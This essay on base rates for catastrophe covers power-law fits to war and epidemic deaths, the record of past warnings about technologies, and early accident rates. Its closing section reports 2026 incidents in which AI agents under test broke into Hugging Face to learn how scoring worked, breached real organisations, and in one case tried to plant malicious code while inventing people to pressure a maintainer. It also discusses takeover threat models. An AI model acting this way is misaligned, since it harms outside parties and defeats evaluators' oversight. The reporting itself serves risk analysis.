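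Clauset tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and published the results in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He counted only battle deaths. A power law fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 of them, and its tail exponent was 0.53. (He prints 1.53, because he uses the exponent for the chance of an exact death toll, which is always one higher.)

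With that exponent, about 1.6% of these larger wars would be at least as deadly as the Second World War, which had 16.6 million battle deaths. A war above the threshold began roughly every three and a half years, so one at least as deadly as the Second World War should begin about once every 220 years, which gives a 37% chance per century. Clauset puts it at 43%, probably because he averaged over many fits to resampled data instead of using a single exponent.

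Richardson's constant rate conflicts with the idea of a "long peace" since 1945. The psychologist Steven Pinker's 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* makes the best-known case for a decline in war. Clauset asked how surprising the peace would be if nothing had changed. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

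He simulated histories with no underlying change, and 62% of them contained a period at least as quiet as 1940–2003. He calculated that the recent pattern would have to last about another 100 years before it was statistically distinguishable from chance. Even if no large wars occurred after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar view from 565 conflicts since AD 1, including civil wars and civilian deaths. They estimate a tail exponent of about 0.67. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, so Cirillo and Taleb argue that 60 years without one is very weak evidence that the rate has fallen. By the rule of three, a quiet period would have to last about three times the average wait, or 280 years, to be good evidence.

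The required wait is much shorter if wars are measured by the share of humanity they killed. After Cirillo and Taleb rescaled each death toll to today's population, conflicts with at least five million deaths were 35 years apart, so about 105 quiet years would be enough. Cirillo and Taleb object that rescaling inflates the death tolls of ancient wars. Clauset adds that dividing by world population assumes, in effect, that more people in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Clauset's objection is a good one if the question is how wars grow, but estimating a typical person's chance of dying in a war requires the share of the population killed.

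In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to Taleb, Pinker says that his own book spends 21 pages on how historians read trends into random data and a dozen more on the heavy tail of war sizes. He and Taleb therefore agree on more of the statistics than the tone of their exchange suggests. But people have mistaken a lull for a trend before. The historian Henry Thomas Buckle declared in 1858 that war was steadily declining, decades before the two world wars.

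Some statisticians have found signs of a real change in the sizes of wars. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the sizes of all 95 wars in their data instead of only the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely date for a shift towards less deadly wars. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) also found a change around 1950, as well as changes in the 1830s, around 1910 and in 1994. PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* gives a later date. If the pattern has changed several times in two centuries, the latest change may not last either.

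Clauset claims only to rule out a dramatic decline in the likelihood of war. His test needs another century to detect the long peace, so it could easily miss a moderate decline. Cirillo and Taleb are less careful and conclude that humanity has been "as violent as usual" for 500 years, although they say earlier in the same paper that the data neither support nor contradict a change.

### Pandemics and biological attacks

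In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied their method to 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for more than a third of the deaths, and without it the average would be about 3 million.

The estimated tail exponent for epidemic deaths, about 0.62, is based on the 25 or so epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people. The range within one standard error is 0.47 to 0.91. If an epidemic kills at least a million people, the chance that it kills at least eight billion is about 1.5% with an exponent of 0.47 and 0.03% with an exponent of 0.91.

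The data may not follow a power law. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) fitted the same 72 epidemics just as well with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. A log-normal also allows enormous epidemics, but their probability falls faster with size than under a power law, and the average death toll is finite. When Corral simulated 72 epidemics from the log-normal, they passed the checks that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law. The fitted power-law exponent also rose when he left out more of the smaller epidemics, as expected if the data are log-normal.

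Cirillo and Taleb checked what would happen if their historical figures were wrong. They changed each death toll at random by up to 20%, and the tail stayed just as heavy. This makes unreliable records less of a concern, but Cirillo and Taleb could still have chosen the wrong curve.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death tolls for 182 of them. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and treatments later changed how epidemics end. They measured each epidemic's intensity (deaths per year as a share of world population) and found a tail exponent of 0.71.

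Unlike Richardson, they let the rate of new epidemics vary, and found that it had varied ninefold. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu would occur on average every 91 years at the rate of that time, but every 400 years at the rate of 2000–2019. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they think possible within decades, the average interval would fall from 400 years to 127. The risk may therefore change severalfold within a century even if the distribution of sizes stays the same.

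Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extended such curves to human extinction. They used an exponent of 0.5 for terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then 5,000,000,000<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 0.0014%. They assumed one attack a year and a one in ten chance that an attack on this scale leads to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

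For war, they used an exponent of 0.41 and assumed that a new war starts every two years. They also assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for one in ten wars on this scale, and that one in ten of those would lead to extinction. The resulting extinction risk is 1 in 2 million a year.

Both calculations set the minimum size of an event at one death, which does not match the events they count. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite killed anyone, so assuming one deadly attack a year makes the first estimate about 40 times too high. The second estimate is probably too low. It assumes a new war every two years, which is also the rate in Clauset's data, but those data include only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Setting the minimum at 1,000 deaths would raise the estimate about 17-fold. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the method naive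 and warn that their figures could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### Using the curves for AI

The table shows what each fitted curve implies for the same question, assuming that the power laws hold exactly above a million deaths and that the world's population does not limit the death toll.

| Fit | Tail exponent | Chance that an event that kills at least a million people kills eight billion |
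|---|---|---|
| Clauset, wars between states | 0.53 | 0.85% |
| Cirillo and Taleb, armed conflicts | 0.67 | 0.25% |
| Cirillo and Taleb, epidemics | 0.62 | 0.39% |
| Corral, epidemics, power law | 0.34 | 4.5% |
| Corral, epidemics, log-normal | none | 0.16% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, chemical and biological terrorism | 0.5 | 1.1% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, wars | 0.41 | 2.5% |

Corral's two fits to the same epidemics differ by a factor of nearly 30, because curves that agree closely within the range of the data can differ widely beyond it. A death toll of eight billion is far beyond that range. The largest war on record, the Second World War, killed about 73 million people by Cirillo and Taleb's count, and eight billion is 110 times as many. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic killing most of humanity would now occur at least once every 12,000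 years on average, but the most intense epidemic in their record, the 1918 flu, killed 0.57% of the world's population a year.

A power law also has no upper limit, although a death toll can't exceed the world population. Cirillo and Taleb therefore replace each death toll *y* with −*H* ln(1 − *y*/*H*), where *H* is the world population, and fit the power law to the result. (This formula leaves out a small adjustment for the minimum size.) With eight billion people, a toll of one million hardly changes, four billion becomes 5.5 billion, and eight billion becomes infinite. The method gives a finite average, and raises the average for epidemics from 4.9 million deaths to 7 million.

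But the method treats extinction as an infinitely large event, which has a probability of exactly zero under a power law. With an exponent of 0.5, the method gives an event that kills a million people about a 0.5% chance of killing at least 99% of humanity and no chance of killing everyone, whereas the simple formula gives it a 1.1% chance of killing everyone. We can't tell from history which estimate is closer, because no conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the people alive.

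The most serious objection is that an AI catastrophe might have a different cause from anything in these records. Even among wars, the cause affects how likely the largest death tolls are. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* and found that wars become very large by escalating, not just by lasting a long time. A war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier from one year to the next as ten times less deadly. But very large civil wars tended to calm down, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. A forecast of world wars based on civil wars would therefore be too low.

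AI differs from both kinds of war much more than they differ from each other. An AI system that was trying to take control might harm very few people until it could succeed, so there might not be a series of smaller disasters to extrapolate from. The lack of such disasters so far is also weak evidence. No AI disaster has killed a million people in the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, but by the same arithmetic as for wars, that rules out only an average wait between such disasters of less than about 16 months.

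A forecaster could instead try to fit a curve to AI incidents. Freitas-Groff did this but called the fit poor, and recent studies do not seem to have tried it. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from a tracker at MIT, and *AI Harmonics* (2025) compares types of harm, but both rank severity instead of counting deaths. An incident rated 4 is worse than one rated 2 by an unknown factor, so nobody can calculate an exponent from the ratings. Severe cases are also scarce. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of the incidents in an analysis of autonomous vehicles were rated negligible or minor.

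The closest recent work is on insurance. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) argues that losses from cyber incidents plausibly follow a power law, because companies share technologies and suppliers. For example, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike hit many companies at once. AI failures could spread the same way if thousands of companies relied on a few models. But financial losses are a poor guide to how many people such a failure would kill.

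The historical curves are more useful for harm AI might cause in familiar ways, such as helping someone start an epidemic or drawing states into a war. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, conflicts that killed at least a million people were 34 years apart on average. With their exponent of 0.67, a conflict would kill eight billion people about once every 14,000 years, a chance of 0.7% per century. If AI made conflicts that kill at least a million people twice as common, the chance would be about 1.5%. If their frequency stayed the same but AI made them escalate more, so that the exponent fell to 0.5, the chance would be about 3%. Someone who puts the risk from AI-driven war at 20% this century therefore has to explain why AI would change war by much more than this.

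These figures are a rough guide to ordinary misuse and accidents, not a strict upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb note that a war today could reach everyone, whereas a war in ancient Italy could not have reached Australia. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think the main future danger is technology that lets many more people build advanced biological weapons, a danger their historical data leave out. In a 2008 survey they cite, the median respondent gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, about 150 times what their terrorism curve gives for the same period. They consider the survey subjective and unreliable, but its respondents could at least take new technology into account.

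## How often past warnings about new technologies came true

People who doubt that AI is dangerous often say that every new technology frightens people and that the fears nearly always turn out to be wrong. Many of them cite Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper clippings about the dangers of things like bicycles, lifts and radio. In endorsements on the site, the investor Marc Andreessen describes worry about AI as one more panic, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng wonders whether the archive will one day feature today's warnings of extinction.

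People who worry about AI have their own list of warnings that came true, about asbestos, leaded petrol and other hazards that governments ignored for decades. Neither this list nor the sceptics' list of failed warnings gives a base rate, because each leaves out the warnings that turned out the other way. taw's class of failed prophecies had the same fault.

### What a fair dataset would need

A researcher estimating a base rate would have to decide what counts as a warning before checking which ones came true. The result will depend heavily on her rule, since a newspaper column against bicycles and a laboratory report that a chemical causes tumours could both count. She should record who gave each warning and how much they knew about the technology. She should also record how severe the predicted harm was, because a modest warning about a technology can come true even when an extreme one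 doesn't.

Each warning also needs a deadline, or nobody can show it was wrong. In July 2024 Anslow, who curates Pessimists Archive, wrote about experts who had warned that deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) would cause chaos in elections. He called the result an anti-climax, but the headline, "Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet", left open the possibility that the warning would come true later.

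The hardest warnings to classify are the ones that people acted on. Suppose a researcher collects 40 warnings, of which 10 came true, 20 were false, and 10 described harms that people averted. If she counts the last 10 as false, the rate of correct warnings is 10 out of 40, or 25%. If she leaves them out, it is 10 out of 30, or 33%. If she counts them as correct, it is 20 out of 40, or 50%.

Someone who wants to know how often harm follows a warning, given that people respond to some warnings, should use 25%. A government deciding whether to respond should use 50%, because it needs to know what would happen without a response. Leaving out the averted harms gives the same answer as assuming that a third of them would have happened if nobody had responded. A third is probably too low, since people are more likely to act on warnings backed by good evidence.

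The researcher will rarely be sure that action prevented a harm. If she thinks each of the 10 harms had a 60% chance of happening without action, she should count them as six correct warnings, which makes the rate 40%.

Even a careful dataset would miss warnings that nobody gave in public, and some scientists probably keep their concerns to themselves. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, points out that scientists who raise concerns about novel catastrophes may face disapproval both as doomsayers and for holding unconventional views.

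### Lists of false alarms and ignored warnings

If you look only at technologies that people now take for granted, most of the warnings you find will look foolish, because you leave out cases like asbestos. Feifer (2018) describes reading old predictions of doom about "dozens of innovations now taken for granted" and concludes that such fears have a poor track record. *Historical predictions that technology would bring calamity have largely failed* (Vickers, Mokyr and Ziebarth, 2016) reaches the same conclusion. Feifer and Anslow made the podcast Pessimists Archive, and the project of the same name says its supporters fund it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress".

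The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has the opposite bias. Its first volume, from 2001, covers 14 hazards, and in every case people failed to act on early warnings. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. The second volume, from 2013, also consists mostly of ignored warnings, though according to PreventionWeb, five of its stories show the benefits of acting quickly.

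In that volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reviews 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators overreacted. Hansen and Tickner found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts. Many came from publications by critics of regulation, such as the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Hansen and Tickner accepted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

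| How Hansen and Tickner classified the case | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

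They conclude that false positives are "few and far between". The result is embarrassing for the critics, since nearly a third of their supposed false alarms concerned real risks. But more than the 4 warnings in the last row, out of 88, were false. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was also false, and it is missing from that row only because no regulator acted on it. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the table would contain 28 true warnings and 15 false ones, with the rest unsettled or hard to classify.

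Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the review labels many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a statistical association as proof of a cause. Some of the review's classifications do look doubtful. It lists the flavour enhancer MSG as a real risk, though food regulators generally consider it safe. It also lists mad cow disease and its human form as undecided, though the human form had killed well over a hundred people in Britain.

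Only two of the four false positives, saccharin and food irradiation, were fears about a technology. The other two were about natural diseases, one of which was swine flu. In 1976 a new flu strain similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected 12 soldiers in New Jersey, one of whom died. Officials reasoned partly from a base rate, since no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Only 40 million of 200 million Americans got the vaccine, and the programme caused some deaths. The epidemic never came, and vaccinating a fifth of the population is unlikely to have prevented it, so this alarm was almost certainly false.

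### A less biased sample

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University probably has the fairest sample of past warnings. His book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, reviewed in Resources under the same title, examines 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had collected in a 1977 book. Lawless chose them because they were controversial, at a time when the truth about many of them was still unclear. With almost 30 more years of evidence, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

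That is 58%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. The figure also covers only health warnings that became public controversies. The classifications are open to dispute here too. Mazur counts the 1959 American scare over a herbicide on cranberries, which was feared to cause cancer, as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner count it as undecided.

Mazur also looked for signs that a warning was true. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares. The amount of news coverage made no difference.

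AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for people who acted against a threat a decade or more in advance. A researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 cases and scored it on features such as how novel the threat was and how much feedback people got while preparing for it. Two of the cases involved predictions that failed, including the mass famine forecast in Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*. The survey rejected Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol as a poor example, even though his warning was correct, because lead was already causing harm. Its scores therefore can't show how often warnings come true. Carl Shulman, who helped compile a similar list for *Can we know what to do about AI*, cautions that many cases on that list are famous because the prediction was right or had a large effect.

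Warnings about media are harder to score than warnings about chemicals. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a 1941 article in which the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Researchers later asked nearly identical questions about comics, television, video games and social media. Orben found that evidence never put an end to these worries, and that people moved on to the next technology instead.

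A fear can fade without anybody disproving it. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a 2023 study, reports that people are less likely to believe a technology corrupts the young if they have personal experience of it. Old fears about radio may seem funny mainly because everyone is used to radio. Many of the media panics should probably count as undecided, not as false alarms.

No newer dataset seems to solve these problems. The Effective Altruism Forum post *please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech* reports that its author asked several people in AI safety for a dataset of past predictions of doom and never found one. The post suggests that such a dataset record whether several of a technology's developers thought it was dangerous.

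### Four warnings that are hard to code

In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed to cut CFCs two years later. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that this action prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The warning came true, but people averted most of the harm, so a dataset that allows only one code per warning will misrepresent it. Ozone depletion is one of the 88 supposed false alarms.

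The European Environment Agency dates the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898, but Britain did not ban the last forms of it until 1999. The diseases take decades to develop, so a researcher who gave every warning 20 years to come true might have recorded this one as false. The share of warnings that came true also depends on whether she counts a hazard once or separately for each use. Hansen and Tickner count asbestos twice, as a real risk in schools and as an alarm about hair dryers that did not lead to regulation.

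The year 2000 bug arose because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, which suggests that much of the alarm was exaggerated. However, those countries often used software that its makers had already repaired. The modest warning that unrepaired programs would make errors was correct, and programmers prevented most of the harm, but the extreme warning that society would collapse was probably false.

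In the 1970s biologists feared that recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, might create dangerous new microbes. They paused some experiments and agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference in 1975. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) says that these measures were effective and that everyone observed the moratorium. But if everyone observed it, there is no comparison group to show whether the measures prevented any harm. Better evidence is that no epidemic followed when American authorities relaxed the guidelines a few years later, so most of the experiments were probably never very dangerous.

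### Warnings of human extinction

Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes this as a possible end to all life on Earth. It did not happen, and other people's later fears have not come true either: that particle colliders would create black holes or strange forms of matter that would destroy the planet, or that tiny self-replicating machines would consume everything living.

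Three failed warnings out of three show very little about how often such warnings come true. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, they rule out only a chance above 63%, at 95% confidence. Twenty failed warnings out of twenty would rule out only a chance above 14%. The survivorship problem may weaken even these limits.

The three cases also differ in how good they are as evidence. Nobody has built the self-replicating machines, so that warning has not been tested. Physicists had strong reasons to dismiss the other two. They calculated that burning air would lose heat faster than it produced it. For colliders, they could point out that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years, which is an outside view based on an enormous number of cases.

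AI experts have not been able to dismiss the risk in the same way, and many leading researchers still think extinction is possible. The cases of the bomb and the colliders show that experts can sometimes dispel a fear of extinction, but they provide very little evidence about a fear that many experts still have.

### What this means for warnings about AI

More than half of the warnings about technology in Mazur's sample were valid, as were many of the examples that sceptics cite as false alarms. This evidence contradicts the sceptics' claim that such warnings are almost always wrong. When researchers report that an AI product already in use is harming people in a specific way, it is reasonable to start with roughly even odds that they are right.

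That starting point does not apply to warnings of human extinction from AI. Most of the warnings Mazur studied concerned products already in use, whose effects scientists could study, whereas AI systems able to overpower humanity do not yet exist. His signs of a true warning also give mixed results for AI. Many of the warnings come from leading scientists, but often in open letters and essays instead of ordinary research reports, and at a time when the news is full of other fears about AI.

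A base rate also can't settle whether to act on a warning, because that depends on how the precaution's drawbacks compare with the harm it would prevent. If half of all warnings would come true when ignored, a precaution that works is worth taking whenever its drawbacks are less than half as large as that harm. Price emphasises that wrongly dismissing a warning of catastrophe is extremely harmful, so even a small probability could justify precautions. But someone still has to estimate that probability, and past warnings are almost no help.

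If governments restrict AI and no disaster follows, sceptics will say the warnings were false, and the people who gave them will say the restrictions worked. People who warn about AI could make this easier to settle by saying what harm they expect by when, how bad it would be, and what would happen in countries that take no precautions. Comparing countries would work for harms such as fraud, but not for a loss of control that spread everywhere from one careless country.

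## Accident records of new technologies in their early years

Once people start using a new technology, they can count its accidents instead of guessing. The base rate is that count divided by exposure, which is the amount of use in which an accident could have happened, measured in units such as flights, rocket launches or years of reactor operation.

The accident rate of a new technology usually starts high and falls as people gain experience. People often describe this fall with a learning curve, *r* = *aN*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *r* is the accident rate, *N* is the total exposure so far, *a* is the starting rate and *b* measures how fast people learn. If *b* is 0.5, every doubling of experience cuts the rate by 29%, and a hundredfold increase cuts it by 90%. The curve does not explain why the rate falls. In most of the cases below, it fell only after people worked out what had gone wrong.

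### Boilers, aircraft and rockets

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates how often steamboat boilers exploded on America's western rivers between 1825 and 1860. The table combines the paper's yearly rates with its traffic figures. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
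|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 3.8 | 20 |
| 1847–51 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 1853–60 | 0.2 | 3 |

Between the first two periods, explosions became about a quarter as common, but deaths only halved. Later boats carried more people, so each explosion killed more. Carrying more people per boat also lowers the number of explosions per person-mile without making any boiler safer, so deaths are the better measure here.

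Part of the improvement came from a mechanical change. The pumps that fed water to the boilers originally ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. The water level then fell while the fires kept burning, and the hot metal weakened. Most explosions happened at or near docks. Shortly before 1852, many owners installed a separate pump that kept working while the boat stood still.

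An 1838 law required inspections but set no standards for them, and Langlois and colleagues found that it had no measurable effect. A stricter 1852 law made inspectors test every boiler each year at one and a half times its working pressure. In 1853 the explosion rate was less than a quarter of the rate projected from the earlier trend. By then there had been about 240 explosions since 1825. Other dangers remained. In the first eleven months of 1860, collisions killed 308 people on American steamboats and explosions killed 93, according to figures Osborne takes from a magazine of the time.

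Early airlines were dangerous too. By a common estimate, American airlines had about one fatal accident for every million miles flown in the late 1920s. Jets then introduced new kinds of failure. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service in 1952, and two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the fuselage cracked, which showed that repeated flights had weakened the metal.

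An often-quoted count for airline jets in the United States gives 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, fewer than 2 ten years later and about 0.1 by the 2010s. The 1959 figure is based on very few accidents, because American airlines had only just begun flying jets. More reliable engines, flight simulators, instruments that warn pilots of nearby ground, and the practice of investigating every serious crash and publishing the cause all helped lower the rate.

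Rocket companies expect early failures. An industry rule of thumb is that about half of new rockets fail on their first flight. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times between 2006 and 2008, for a different reason each time, and reached orbit on the fourth attempt. Its successor, Falcon 9, has flown more than 500 times and lost its payload three times. SpaceX could learn this way because no one was aboard the rockets that failed.

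### Nuclear reactors

The base rate for the worst nuclear accidents is uncertain because it comes from very few events. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2018) counted four core melts in power reactors up to the end of 2011. The world's power reactors had by then run for 14,766 reactor-years, which gives about one core melt every 3,700 reactor-years. The 95% confidence interval runs from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548 reactor-years.

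The result also depends on what counts as an accident. Rose and Sweeting count the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima as one event because the same tsunami caused them all. Counting them separately would give one accident in about 2,500 reactor-years. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry page, lists three significant accidents in over 18,500 reactor-years, or one in about 6,200.

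All these rates are well above what engineers had calculated in advance. A 1975 American study listed the ways a reactor core could melt, added up their probabilities and arrived at one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. This was an inside view, and the record suggests it was too low by a factor of about five. Defenders reply that most such studies cover only failures that begin inside the plant, and so should not be compared with a record that includes a tsunami. That may excuse the method, but anyone who used the figure as the total risk would still have underestimated it.

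Four core melts are too few to show whether operators learned from experience, so Rose and Sweeting also examined smaller accidents. In a list of 99, the yearly accident rate per reactor fell from 0.010 in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, while total operating experience grew about 150-fold. On the learning curve above, that is a fall of only 12% for each doubling of experience. A second list, with 16 accidents, showed no learning. The United States had 54 of the accidents on the first list, when the rate elsewhere would predict about 15. American reactors may have been less safe, or Americans may have reported more of their accidents.

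Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, used a larger set of 174 events and measured each by its cost. They found that the rate of events costing at least $20 million dropped after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and then stayed at roughly 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide.

After a fire at Windscale in England in 1957, reactor designers adopted the principle of putting several barriers between the fuel and the outside world. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators got full simulators of their own control rooms. The typical accident then cost much less, but the largest became more extreme. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016) attributes 84% of the damage in an enlarged dataset of nuclear accidents to Chernobyl and Fukushima. These changes seem to have prevented moderate accidents much better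 than catastrophic ones.

Some nuclear experts say that nobody can calculate such rates, because engineers change the reactors after every accident and the next accident always happens to a slightly different machine. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers have the same problem with customers who learn from their mistakes, yet still find patterns stable enough to set prices. Their answer is reasonable for reactors, most of which have changed slowly over decades.

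### Escapes from laboratories

We can't calculate a comparable rate for laboratory escapes, because nobody records how many hours the world's laboratories spend working with dangerous pathogens. In a 2023 review, Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found 16 reported escapes between 2000 and 2021. Some laboratories have probably chosen not to report others.

The clearest cluster of laboratory accidents followed the SARS epidemic, which ended in July 2003. Within ten months, despite repeated warnings, researchers had caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, then Taipei, then Beijing. The Beijing infections spread outside the laboratory and killed one person.

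The response to a smallpox infection was more effective. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. The World Health Organization then persuaded laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over, until only two sites officially held the virus. No known laboratory infection has occurred since. The response removed most of the exposure to the virus and did not depend on making each hour of work safer.

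### AI incidents and the missing denominator

The AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in 2020, lists events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. It gained 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in the year before. These counts don't give an accident rate, because nobody knows how much people use all AI systems together. Incidents per ChatGPT user fell, since ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 100 million to 300 million over roughly the same period, but this doesn't show that AI became safer, because many of the incidents, such as scams with faked voices, have nothing to do with ChatGPT. Most entries come from news reports, so the count also depends on what journalists notice, much as the nuclear lists depend on who reports.

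The most important incidents of 2026 happened during the companies' own tests. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, described earlier. It concluded that the attack served mainly to discover how the test was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. To calculate a rate, a forecaster would also need the number of similar tests in which agents stayed within bounds.

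One such number comes from the *Incident Report* of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The report describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, or 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

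The rate varied widely by model. Nine of the ten runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 in which AISI used it (21%), and one came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs, though by the rule of three their true rate could be as high as 7%.

AISI's test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

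The 8% therefore doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, where the filters are on and most tasks have nothing to do with hacking. It is imprecise even for AISI's own conditions. The true rate there would probably lie between 4% and 15% if the runs were independent, but some of the ten cases helped to cause others, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents followed them.

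### Whether AI can become safe as aircraft did

LeCun, who dismisses fears of extinction from AI, expects decades of careful engineering to make it very safe, just as it did for airliners. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he says that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on board without testing it. TIME's editors added that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that slight mistakes with AI "may hurt some people", as they did with cars and aeroplanes.

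His critics answer that this works only if people survive the early failures and notice them. A test flight puts a few pilots at risk and shows how the aircraft will behave with passengers. Yudkowsky argues that AI has no equivalent, because a system too weak to overpower humanity can pass every test without showing what a stronger one would do, and nobody could repair a mistake in the stronger one afterwards.

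How much this matters depends on how many failures the learning takes. If each failure has a chance *q* of being unrecoverable, the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Humanity was certain to survive 240 boiler explosions, because for humanity as a whole *q* was zero. If *q* were 1% for AI, the chance of getting through 240 failures would be 9%. If *q* were 0.1%, it would be 79%. LeCun in effect thinks *q* is zero or close to it, at least while AI is still unsafe. The accident records of other technologies cannot show whether he is right, because none of their accidents could have ended humanity.

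The incidents of 2026 give LeCun some support. AISI found no real-world harm from its agents. It identified several causes, published them and began building tighter internet controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a run. This is close to how air accident investigators work. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that LeCun blames the Hugging Face break-in on poor isolation and human design faults, and AISI's account of its own test partly fits this explanation. But human faults also caused most boiler explosions, which continued for decades. The explanation helps his case only if companies correct such faults before the systems become much more dangerous.

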